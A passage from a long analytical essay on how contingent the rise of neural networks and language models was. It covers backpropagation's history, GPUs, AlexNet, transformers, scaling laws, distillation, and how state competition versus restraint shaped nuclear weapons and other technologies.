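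Olazaran argues that people treated a proof about simple networks as if it applied to all networks because symbolic AI had the money, computers and institutions behind it. He makes a good case that this conclusion went beyond the evidence. But he starts from the premise that technical superiority cannot explain how a scientific controversy ends, so his study can't establish whether the sceptics were right on the technical merits. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a bigger machine would have been pointless with the components of the time.

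The collapse was also mainly American. In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2022) points out that Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa were training networks with several layers, one layer at a time, in Soviet Ukraine from 1965. Shun-ichi Amari trained a five-layer network in Japan a few years later. Schmidhuber, who directed a Swiss AI laboratory, admits that he has a stake in how people tell this history.

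### The discoveries of backpropagation

Several people found backpropagation, or most of it, before it became famous:

| Who | When | What they had | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Kelley, Arthur Bryson, Stuart Dreyfus | early 1960s | A forerunner for control problems, such as choosing a flight path | Control engineers used it |
| Seppo Linnainmaa | 1970 | The general, efficient method, for tracing rounding errors | It appeared in a Finnish master's thesis that did not mention neural networks |
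| Paul Werbos | early 1970s to 1982 | The method, and the idea of training neural networks with it | He applied it to political forecasting in his 1974 thesis and to neural networks in a later paper |
| David Parker, Yann LeCun | 1985 | Similar methods for neural networks, found separately | Few people noticed at first |
| David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton, Ronald Williams | 1982 to 1986 | The method, and experiments in which the inner layers learned useful features | Their 1986 paper made it standard |

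Hinton has called press reports that he invented backpropagation "completely wrong", according to Synced (2020). The discoveries of the 1980s seem to have been independent. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after making its own discovery. Werbos suspected that his idea had reached the group by word of mouth, but Rumelhart firmly denied this when Olazaran asked him.

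This is strong evidence that somebody would have found the method, but weaker evidence that people would have used it. Werbos says that he took the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 and got a cool reception, and that his thesis committee at Harvard wanted a different application. Even Hinton was reluctant. When Rumelhart explained backpropagation to him in 1982, Hinton objected that training would get stuck at mediocre solutions, and he spent more than a year on another method, the Boltzmann machine. Liu reports that when Hinton later asked his research group for volunteers to program backpropagation, none of the ten students agreed.

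Cheaper computers probably explain why the idea took hold in the mid-1980s. Schmidhuber estimates that compute cost about a thousandth as much in 1985 as in 1970, and researchers were getting desktop machines they could experiment on.

### The groups that kept going

In the 1970s a small number of people in Europe, Japan and the United States kept working on neural networks, many of them as a way to study the brain. After 1986 the field grew quickly, then lost ground again. Hinton later explained in an interview, quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), that support vector machines had beaten backpropagation at reading handwritten digits, which had been one of backpropagation's showpieces. A support vector machine finds the boundary that separates two classes of examples by the widest margin. Support vector machines had tidier mathematics and were easier to train.

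Canada gave neural network research unusual support. Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987 with funding from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which supports long-term work by small groups of scientists. In 2004 the institute started a programme on neural computation under Hinton, whose members included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues reported that they could train deep networks (those with many layers) by first training each layer separately on unlabelled data. This revived interest in deep networks, although Schmidhuber had published a similar method in 1991.

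The method turned out to be unnecessary. In 2010 Dan Cireşan, in Schmidhuber's Swiss laboratory, trained deep networks with plain backpropagation on graphics processors and set a record error rate of 0.35 per cent in recognising handwritten digits. The Canadian programme probably contributed most by keeping talented people in the field, several of whom later led it. The Swiss result shows that progress was also possible elsewhere.

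### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Ordinary processors are good at following complicated instructions one after another, but neural networks mostly need to multiply large tables of numbers, which involves many simple calculations that can run in parallel. Hooker argues that this mismatch helps explain why researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s but did not widely accept deep networks until much later. Symbolic AI, by contrast, already had Lisp and Prolog, two programming languages well suited to logical rules, and engineers designed several of the special AI computers of the 1980s to run them.

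Neural networks got their chance from hardware built for video games. To draw a scene, a graphics processor does the same simple calculation for many points at once, and neural networks need something similar. Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung ran a small neural network on a graphics processor in 2004, and a group at Microsoft trained image-recognition networks on them in 2006. In 2009, Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng of Stanford reported that a graphics processor could train a large network up to 70 times faster than an ordinary dual-core processor, cutting the time for a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. Cireşan's record followed a year later.

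Hooker calls this a fluke, which is fair for the chips, since game players paid for their development. It is less fair for the software, because the chipmaker Nvidia deliberately opened its graphics processors to other kinds of calculation with tools it released in 2007. Four groups in three countries also had the same idea within six years, which suggests that the match between the chips and neural networks was fairly easy to notice once the chips were cheap.

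We can roughly estimate how long neural networks would have been delayed without graphics processors. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski calculated in 1987 that the cost of computing had fallen about tenfold every five years, which agrees with Schmidhuber's figure of a thousandfold fall over fifteen years. If the cost of computing on ordinary processors had kept falling at that rate, the delay would have been 5 × log₁₀(s) years, where s is how many times faster a graphics processor is than an ordinary processor for the same money.

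| Speed advantage lost | Delay |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2 years |
| 10 times | 5 years |
| 70 times | 9 years |

The top row uses the average gap that engineers at Intel found in 2010 across a range of programs carefully tuned for both kinds of chip. Intel sells ordinary processors, so it had a reason to look for a small gap. The bottom row uses Stanford's best case. If ordinary processors had improved more slowly than this after 2005, as many engineers think they did, the delay would have been longer. But people could also have shortened it by spending more. In 2012 Google trained a network to recognise cats with 16,000 ordinary processor cores, and a year later another team needed only a few machines with graphics processors for the same task. Graphics processors were therefore a prerequisite of cost, in the terms used earlier, and not a strict one.

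### ImageNet and AlexNet

Large networks also need many examples. In 2009 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that they had gathered from the web and paid online workers to label. From 2010 they ran a yearly contest in which programs had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million labelled pictures to learn from. The main score was how often the right label was missing from a program's five best guesses.

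| Year | Winning error rate | Winning method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Hand-designed image features with a support vector machine |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Similar |
| 2012 | 15.3% | AlexNet, a deep neural network |
| 2015 | 3.6% | A much deeper neural network |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton built AlexNet in Toronto. It had 60 million weights and took five or six days to train on two graphics cards made for games. In the 2012 contest it made about 40 per cent fewer mistakes than the runner-up, which had an error rate of 26.2 per cent. The winning entry had trained on some extra pictures, but a version trained only on the contest's own pictures still had an error rate of 16.4 per cent. Within a few years nearly every serious entrant used a deep network.

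Little in AlexNet was new. It was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns all over a picture. Schmidhuber traces that design to Kunihiko Fukushima in 1979, and the simple activation function in its units to a paper Fukushima published in 1969. Schmidhuber's laboratory had already won smaller contests with DanNet, a network that ran on graphics processors. DanNet won four in a row between May 2011 and September 2012, on Chinese handwriting, traffic signs and two kinds of medical or biological image. In the first round of the traffic-sign contest, it scored 98.98 per cent, another convolutional network by Pierre Sermanet and LeCun in New York scored 98.97, and people scored 98.81.

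Deep networks were improving speech recognition at the same time. In 2011 researchers at Microsoft used them to cut the word error rate on recorded telephone conversations from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent.

Deep networks would therefore probably have taken over image recognition within a few years even if nobody in Toronto had entered the 2012 contest. But some of the groups behind this evidence were connected. LeCun belonged to the Canadian programme, and Microsoft's speech researchers had worked with Hinton's group, which leaves perhaps two or three separate lines of work. Later ImageNet contests can't show what would have happened without AlexNet, because by then entrants had seen it.

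### Whether it could have gone differently

Papert wrote in 1988 that researchers could have done the famous backpropagation experiments "in 1970 with ease", because the experiments ran on small computers. But he told Olazaran that doing so would have made no difference, because nobody was paying attention. Minsky thought the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive.

Later events mostly support Minsky's doubt. Backpropagation was widely known from 1986, when computers were far cheaper than in 1970, but neural networks took another 26 years to dominate AI. Discovering backpropagation earlier would probably have brought forward the excitement of the late 1980s, and perhaps the disappointment that followed. To show otherwise, somebody would need to find a valuable task that a network small enough for a 1970s computer could do better than the alternatives. Nobody seems to have looked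 for one systematically.

A rich funder might also have built the right hardware sooner. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that chips for neural networks would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon. If AlexNet's two graphics cards cost about 1,000 dollars in 2012, then at Sejnowski's rate the same computing power would have cost roughly 10,000 dollars in 2007, 100,000 in 2002, 1 million in 1997 and 10 million in 1992. Researchers would also have needed many trial runs, and before the web they could hardly have collected a million labelled photographs. But a government or a large company could probably have done the AlexNet experiment around 2000 if anybody had believed in it.

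So neural networks could easily have come to dominate AI a decade earlier, or some years later. Even a determinist can accept this, but it is hard to reconcile with Barnett and colleagues' view that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites are in place. The algorithms were ready by 1989 and a rich buyer could have afforded the compute about ten years later, but the breakthrough still had to wait for a few researchers whom most of their colleagues had ignored.

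The broader shift from hand-written rules to learning from data looks much harder to avoid. It was well under way before neural networks became dominant. Schmidhuber notes that a history of AI written in the early 2000s would have emphasised support vector machines and probabilistic and statistical methods, which also learn from data. The systems that won ImageNet in 2010 and 2011 learned from examples too, although people had designed the features they used.

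Neural networks in particular gained as data grew, partly because their training scales well to large datasets. In its standard form, a support vector machine compares every training example with every other. For the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, that makes 3.6 billion comparisons, which take up about 14 gigabytes at four bytes each. For ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures, it makes 1.44 trillion, or nearly 6 terabytes. Researchers had less demanding approximations, but a neural network learns from a few examples at a time, so the computation needed for each pass through the data grows only in proportion to the size of the dataset.

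Even so, another method might have done as well. Support vector machines were the main rival in the 1990s and 2000s, but researchers have tried few alternatives to neural networks with anything like the same compute. Hooker admits that it is hard to work out whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can influence hardware as well as adapt to it, by writing algorithms for machines that do not exist yet to give manufacturers a reason to build them. By Hooker's figures, however, a new chip takes two or three years and 30 to 80 million dollars to produce.

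The success of neural networks has produced its own increasing returns, as manufacturers now design chips around the multiplications that these networks need. Hooker cites capsule networks as an idea that suffered as a result. Hinton and two colleagues proposed them in 2017 to fix weaknesses in convolutional networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialised chips, so their failure to catch on is poor evidence about how good the idea was.

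## How contingent the rise of language models was

After AlexNet, few AI researchers doubted that large neural networks worked, but nobody knew which tasks they would do best. That task turned out to be predicting text. A language model is a network that uses the text so far to estimate how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. To write, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats.

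Until 2017 most neural language models used the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary. That year eight researchers at Google proposed the transformer, designed for translation. A transformer compares each token directly with the others, and learned weights determine how much each one counts. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons, but a chip can make them all at once, whereas an LSTM must finish one token before it starts the next.

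Developers score a language model by its loss, which is lower when the model gave a higher probability to the words that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that loss falls predictably as developers use more compute. These scaling laws usually have the form

loss = floor + k × C^(−α),

where C is compute and α is a small number. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an α of 0.093 for transformers, so ten times as much compute removes about 19 per cent of the loss above the floor. That may not sound like much, but it told companies in advance roughly what they would get for their money.

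### How long the compute had been available

Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize use GPT-4 as an example of how quickly an invention follows its prerequisites. They put the lag at two years, which we can check against estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, of the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. *GPT-4 Predictions* gives each chip's maximum speed as 312 trillion operations a second, so together they could do about 6 × 10¹⁸ a second.

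| End of year | All Nvidia AI chips (operations per second) | GPT-4's chips as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | more than all of them |
| 2018 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 24% |
| 2019 | 5.4 × 10¹⁹ | 11% |
| 2020 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 5% |
| 2021 | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 2% |
| 2022 | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 0.7% |

The date the compute became available depends on how much of the world's supply one project could buy. If the limit was 5 or 10 per cent, Barnett and colleagues are right about 2020. If it was 1 per cent, the compute arrived in mid-2022, about when OpenAI trained the model, so there was no lag.

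The choice of example also partly explains the short lag. Developers tend to train the largest model they can afford, so the newest model nearly always comes soon after the compute for it becomes available. A fairer test is how much earlier people could have trained a useful language model.

On that test, the lag was long. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight estimates that GPT-2, the OpenAI model that first drew wide attention in 2019, took about 10²¹ operations to train. BlueGene/L, a supercomputer that the US government used for nuclear weapons research, could have done that in about 41 days at its 2005 speed. Even GPT-4 could in principle have been trained in 2012. Epoch AI calculates that 16 million graphics cards of the kind that trained AlexNet, costing about 5 billion dollars, could have done 10²⁶ operations in three months. Lee (2025) reports in *Today's largest data center can do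 more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that GPT-4's training took 90 to 100 days. Its chips could have done at most about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, so half as many cards would have been enough, if Nvidia could have made them.

Nobody in 2005 knew about transformers or most of the training methods that GPT-2 relied on. But the transformer did not take much compute to invent. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025; not the Barnett of Mechanize) estimates the compute behind 36 innovations used in two leading open models. The transformer's inventors used one machine with eight chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations for all their published experiments. BlueGene/L could have run those experiments in about 40 hours, and eight of the graphics cards used to train AlexNet could have done so in a little over five weeks at full speed. The real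 total was higher, since inventors rarely report failed experiments, but a lack of compute alone could hardly have delayed the transformer until 2017.

dynomight thinks that people did not build large language models sooner because they did not know that the models would be worth building. When the United States decided to go to the Moon, engineers understood the physics and everyone knew what success would look like. In 2000 nobody knew how to improve language models much, what that would cost or how good the result would be. Researchers therefore moved in small steps, and each promising result attracted a little more money. Someone who knew only that 10²¹ operations would buy a useful text generator might have started years earlier.

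In 2006 Google published counts of word sequences from about a trillion words of web pages, so at least one company already had far more text than the 40 or so gigabytes GPT-2 learned from. This weakens the objection of one reader of dynomight's post, who doubted that anyone could have found enough text in 2005.

### Compute, algorithms and data

A determinist could reply that compute also governed the timing by determining when the right ideas would look good. The best-known estimate of the role of algorithms is from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and co-authors including Besiroglu and Erdil of Mechanize. It found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Developers' use of compute grew about ten-million-fold over a similar period. Measured in factors of ten, compute therefore accounted for about three-fifths of the combined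 gain and algorithms for the rest.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by removing innovations one at a time from small models. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for only about an 8-fold gain, and adding published estimates for others kept the total below 100-fold. They then compared transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and found that the transformer had the larger scaling exponent α, so its advantage grew with scale.

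If the LSTM's α is a fraction r of the transformer's and both have the same floor, the factor by which a transformer saves compute grows in proportion to C^(1−r). If r were three-quarters, an invented figure, using 10,000 times as much compute would make that factor 10 times larger.

Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain when they extrapolate to the compute that notable models used in 2023. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been making models too big and training them on too little text. Their "Chinchilla" scaling law contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6.

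This estimate rests on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, about five orders of magnitude short of the scale in question, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out. The article accepts that scale matters but credits better data at least as much.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on every combination of model designs and text collections published from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better designs by a factor of only 3.7. They warn against concluding that work on designs mattered little, because much of it went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments can't measure.

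Together, these studies weaken the idea that compute and algorithms are separate causes. An idea that helps only at scale can look useless when first tried. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found this in small GPT-style models. Innovations they had classed as dependent on compute made the smaller model worse and neither helped nor hurt the larger one. So although eight chips were enough to invent the transformer, it took far more chips to find out how good it was. This supports the determinists, since the growth of compute limited how early anyone could see the full benefit. But people still had to decide to run the large experiments, and nobody had to do so as soon as they became affordable.

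### Independent discovery and copying

In 2018 four groups released systems that first learned from large amounts of ordinary text and then adapted to particular tasks:

| Month | System | Group | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | ULMFiT | Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder | LSTM |
| February | ELMo | Allen Institute for AI and University of Washington | LSTM |
| June | GPT | OpenAI | transformer |
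| October | BERT | Google | transformer |

Earlier systems had represented each word's meaning with one fixed list of numbers. Jacob Devlin's *Contextual Word Representations with BERT and Other Pre-trained Language Models* gives the example of "bank", which got the same numbers in "bank account" and "river bank". Systems such as ELMo took the surrounding words into account.

Only the first two of these four systems, ULMFiT and ELMo, were close to independent, so this is a weaker case of simultaneous invention than it looks. They came out within weeks of each other, so neither team could have built its system in response to the other's. OpenAI's paper on GPT cited both. Devlin and colleagues (2018) discussed ELMo in *BERT* and made one version of their model the same size as GPT for comparison. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) presents BERT as combining ELMo's use of the words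 on both sides of a given word with GPT's ability to handle many tasks with little redesign. All four teams could also read a 2015 paper in which Andrew Dai and Quoc Le of Google trained LSTMs on unlabelled text before adapting them.

There is therefore good evidence that someone would have trained general-purpose language models by about 2018 without OpenAI or any other single group. The evidence that someone would also have scaled them up is weaker, because few organisations chose to make the models much larger at first. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* counts only two models trained with more than 10²³ operations in 2020, the year of OpenAI's GPT-3, but over 40 released in 2023. Many of the later developers had seen GPT-3's results.

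Google had working chatbots well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It described one called Meena in January 2020 and a stronger one, LaMDA, in May 2021, but did not open either to the general public at the time. Anthropic had also trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and held it back. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, so it is not an independent case, but Google's chatbots show that ChatGPT's basic capability did not depend on OpenAI. When the public got access was still determined by a decision to release, and Drago notes that most people inside OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to succeed.

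Drago adds two other choices that he thinks brought advanced AI forward by decades. Google published the transformer instead of keeping it secret, and wealthy donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return. They pledged a billion dollars, although OpenAI later said it had received about 130 million. His evidence for "decades" is that experts' forecasts of the time until general AI have shortened tenfold since 2020. But this mainly shows that progress surprised the experts, and the forecasts would have shortened just as much if the progress had been inevitable. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* imagines a world where nobody took general AI seriously, and even there the public learns about language models in 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's actual release. A fictional scenario isn't evidence, but a delay of a few years fits the growth of compute better than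 one of decades. By the end of 2022 a GPT-4-sized cluster needed less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's AI chips, so many companies could have afforded the experiment before long.

Reasoning models followed one another even more quickly. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. OpenAI previewed the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own about ten weeks later, and Google followed in December. DeepSeek released its R1 model and published its method in January 2025, and Anthropic released a reasoning model in February.

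A rival that catches up that quickly may have been doing the same work already, started or sped up after seeing that the idea worked, or trained on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. Distillation can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small copy of BERT that kept 97 per cent of its capabilities for 3 per cent of the training compute. Epoch AI thinks distillation may have helped DeepSeek catch up with o1, but that fast general progress in software also explains part of it. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, which made the model harder to copy. In February 2024, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1. These facts suggest that DeepSeek did some of the work independently.

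OpenAI still helped its rivals by showing that the approach worked. dynomight argues that demonstrating an AI system is more dangerous than revealing its technical details, because once people know something is possible, they will pay to work out the details themselves. A rival who succeeds ten weeks after a demonstration was probably close already, but one who succeeds two years later may never have tried without it.

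### Whether language models needed the transformer

ULMFiT and ELMo show that people could build useful language models from LSTMs. It is less clear how much more compute LSTMs would have needed than transformers at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that an LSTM would have needed about 77 times as much compute as a transformer at 2017 levels. Sanderson and colleagues, working from the original translation results, estimate 20 to 50 times as much.

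We can turn these factors into a rough delay. Gundlach and colleagues quote an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year. At that rate, developers would have needed about three years to make up a factor of 77, and about four years to make up the factor of 352 estimated for 2023. Without the transformer, models like those of 2023 might therefore have arrived in about 2027.

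This estimate could be too short, because a count of operations leaves out the transformer's other advantage, that chips can process a whole text in parallel. It also assumes that investors would have kept paying for slower progress. But it could also be too long, since Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs and admit that better settings might narrow the gap. Researchers spent years finding good settings for transformers but never gave LSTMs the same attention. Hooker's worry that ideas can lose because they suit the available hardware badly applies here too.

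Without the transformer, people would also have looked for other designs. In December 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba, which keeps a running summary as an LSTM does but lets chips process the text in parallel during training. IBM's Granite 4.0 models, released in October 2025, included versions with nine Mamba layers for every transformer layer. But that autumn the Chinese company MiniMax returned to full attention, the transformer's method of comparing tokens, because its previous model had used a substitute that needed less computation but did worse on complicated reasoning.

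These results suggest that a good language model can use much less attention than the original transformer did. They do not show that people would have found Mamba in 2017, since its inventors could draw on years of transformer research and on chips and software that had improved alongside that research. Most of the hybrids keep some attention. Leading companies no longer publish full designs for their strongest models, so outsiders in late 2026 cannot tell how much of the 2017 transformer remains in them.

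### Why language came before general-purpose agents

Many researchers in the 2010s expected general AI to grow out of agents, systems that act in a world and learn from the results. In June 2016, three months after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, OpenAI published its technical goals. They were a household robot, an agent that could understand language well enough to be useful, and a single agent that could solve a wide variety of games. In a survey led by Katja Grace that year, machine-learning researchers typically expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant in about six years and AI to write a good high-school essay in about ten. As late as 2021, David Silver, Richard Sutton and two colleagues argued that an agent trained to maximise reward in a rich enough environment could develop general intelligence, including language.

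Some people disagreed at the time. In a talk in December 2016, Yann LeCun compared intelligence to a cake, in which learning from unlabelled data was the cake itself and reinforcement learning only the cherry on top.

Narrow agents did come first. AlphaGo was one, and OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, was another. But these agents could do almost nothing outside their games, whereas GPT-3 could translate, summarise and answer questions in 2020. Broad language ability arrived before broad agents and before the laundry-folding robot.

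OpenAI's early bet on language does not easily explain this order, because OpenAI had invested more in games. By its own figures, training OpenAI Five took about 7 × 10²² operations, roughly seventy times dynomight's estimate for GPT-2. Game-playing agents had funding and talented researchers, but they did not generalise.

The supply of data is a better explanation. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* points out that large models depend on the internet, which had already made writing, pictures and video available in machine-readable form. Nobody had recorded physical work or office tasks on the same scale. Games were an exception, since a computer can play millions of them against itself. OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021, and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said that a lack of data had held the work back.

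Agents also needed language models because reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes, so a system that never succeeds learns nothing. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that reinforcement learning began to work for language models once they were good enough to earn some reward from the start. As an invented example, suppose a task takes 20 correct steps in a row and each step offers 10 options. An agent choosing at random succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts, so in practice it never earns a reward. An agent that has learned enough from text to choose correctly 80 per cent of the time succeeds about once in 87 attempts.

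In the terms used earlier, learning from text first is probably a prerequisite of cost for general-purpose agents, not a strict one. Someone might have built a rich enough simulated world, or recorded enough people at work, to train agents directly. That would have been far more expensive than using text that people had already written for other reasons, so competition would have favoured language first in most reruns of history that had something like the open web. The open web was itself partly a result of choices. If most online writing had stayed inside private networks, their owners would have decided when anyone could train on it.

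OpenAI's later bet on scaling still affected the timing. Google had the text, the chips and the transformer, but OpenAI was the first to show what a language model of GPT-3's size could do.

By late 2026 the two lines of work have merged, and developers train agents by reinforcement learning on top of language models. Patel and Han credit reinforcement learning with much of the progress of the past two years. Data may still limit how quickly agents spread to other kinds of work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that agents would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages will slow AI's progress but not stop it from accelerating. Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter was doubling every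 nine months.

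## When competition forces a technology forward and when it is held back

The companies that quickly followed OpenAI with reasoning models presumably did not want customers to think they had fallen behind. Determinists believe that the same competitive pressure acts on whole societies, and that its effects grow the longer it lasts.

In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe described how competition might shape technology, through a mechanism he called military-economic adaptationism. He thought scholars mostly used the term "technological determinism" to dismiss claims they disliked, and argued that determinists and constructivists could both be right at different scales. People can organise their machines and institutions in many ways, but a society whose choices leave it poorer or weaker than its rivals will tend to copy them, lose ground to them or come under their control. Over centuries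 and across continents, this pressure leaves few paths open. Within one town or one decade, a poor choice does little harm, so people have much more freedom.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country that adopts a technology grows by 2 per cent a year, while an equally rich neighbour that refuses it grows by 1.5 per cent. After 20 years the adopter's economy is 10 per cent larger, a gap the neighbour can live with. After 100 years it is 63 per cent larger, and after 200 years it is 2.7 times as large, a gap the neighbour may not survive.

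Dafoe saw this as one case of a general process in which people try many variants and only some last. The outcome looks determined when which variants last depends on war and trade, and open when it depends on what particular groups of people want, as with Pinch and Bijker's bicycle.

For competition to force a technology forward, rivals must also be within reach. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns kept gunmaking under tight control. *Paths Untaken* (Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) includes this among its cases of restraint, calling it a 250-year ban on firearms, but "ban" is too strong, since farmers kept guns to protect their crops. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers began importing and making modern weapons within a few years.

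### Testing the effect of competition between states

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad looked for this pressure in how nearly 160 countries adopted twenty technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, between 1820 and 2008. They argue that established industries lobby against disruptive technologies, but leaders who fear other states override the lobbying.

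In their model, a government chooses its level of support for a new technology, s, to maximise

3V(s, τ) + g_f(s) + g_c(s).

V is the value of being able to withstand a challenge from abroad, and τ measures how competitive the world is. The term g_f is the technology's effect on established firms, which dislike it, and g_c is its effect on consumers, who like it. V counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all suffer if the country loses a dispute. When τ rises, each extra bit of support for the technology does more for the country's security, so the government provides more support.

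To measure competition, Milner and Solstad used each state's average share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production and energy use. They combined the shares of all n states into an index of concentration:

√[(sum of the squared shares − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)].

The index is lower when power is more evenly spread, which they take to mean more competition. Four states with a quarter of the power each would score 0. If one had 40 per cent and the others 20 each, the score would be 0.2, and if one had 55 per cent and the others 15 each, it would be 0.4. The actual index ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

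When the concentration index fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the use of new technologies per person grew by 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.26, or about 31 per cent faster. This effect was larger than the estimated effects of wars or changes of political regime. Leaving out televisions and cash machines, which hardly help a country to resist attack, made the effect about a fifth larger. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round.

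The main analysis has 82,567 observations, but concentration has only one value per year and had few large swings in two centuries, so the evidence is much weaker than that many independent observations would provide. When Milner and Solstad averaged across the world and accounted for the spread of democracy, the estimated effect shrank by about a third but remained clear.

Their Swedish example shows the mechanism more directly. For more than 25 years the Swedish parliament had rejected state funding for railways, and opponents argued that trains would spread cholera. Private attempts in the 1840s had also failed. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, parliament voted for large public investment in railways, which one supporter compared to building fortifications. By the early 1870s Sweden was spending almost 15 per cent of government revenue on railways.

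This study's main finding is about adoption. Milner and Solstad also checked whether the twenty inventions themselves came faster when power was less concentrated, and found no such link. The study therefore supports Dafoe on how quickly countries take up existing technology, but provides little evidence about the order in which people invent things. It also poses a problem for strict determinists, because in its account the pace of adoption depends on how wars and alliances have distributed power.

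### When restraint should fail

The way Barnett and colleagues explain away nuclear power and cloning amounts to a prediction. Restraint should succeed only where there is a cheap substitute or the advantage is slow to arrive, and fail everywhere else. The table compares six cases:

| Technology | Outcome so far | What held it back | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Invented, but limited to nine states | Treaty, alliances, foreign pressure, cost | Protection by a nuclear ally |
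| Nuclear power | Limited in use in many countries | Protest, referendums, regulation | Coal and gas |
| Human reproductive cloning | Prevented | Laws, medical danger, little demand | Fertility treatment |
| Geoengineering | Experiments delayed, no large-scale use | Scientists' disapproval, campaigners | Cutting emissions, which works slowly |
| Covid vaccine challenge trials | Delayed until after approval of the first vaccines | Ethics boards and medical norms | Ordinary trials, which take longer |
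| CFCs (gases that damage the ozone layer) | Replaced | An international treaty | Other refrigerants |

Their list of failures is mostly European and American, and the printing press had a different history elsewhere. The Ottoman Empire did not license a press for books in Turkish until 1727, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. The empire's Jews had been printing in Hebrew since the 1490s, and historians dispute whether the delay in Turkish was mainly due to an earlier ban or a lack of demand. Still, a powerful state went for centuries without a supposedly irresistible technology in its main written language.

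### Nuclear weapons

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all followed by 1964. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do, the other four being Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Japan, Germany and many others have the industry to build them but have not. According to Verfassungsblog, states began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Sweden dropped its plans in the 1960s, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs around 1990.

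Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. American promises of protection gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less need for them, and American pressure stopped programmes in Taiwan and South Korea. Milner and Solstad point out that the two Cold War superpowers could cooperate to limit the spread of these weapons because they held so much of the world's power.

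Barnett and colleagues could reply that an ally's protection is a substitute for having nuclear weapons. That is reasonable, but diplomats created this substitute, so whether restraint is possible depends partly on politics. Their prediction is right that nuclear weapons would exist and that the great powers would all have them, but it is much less successful at explaining why some 180 countries do without them.

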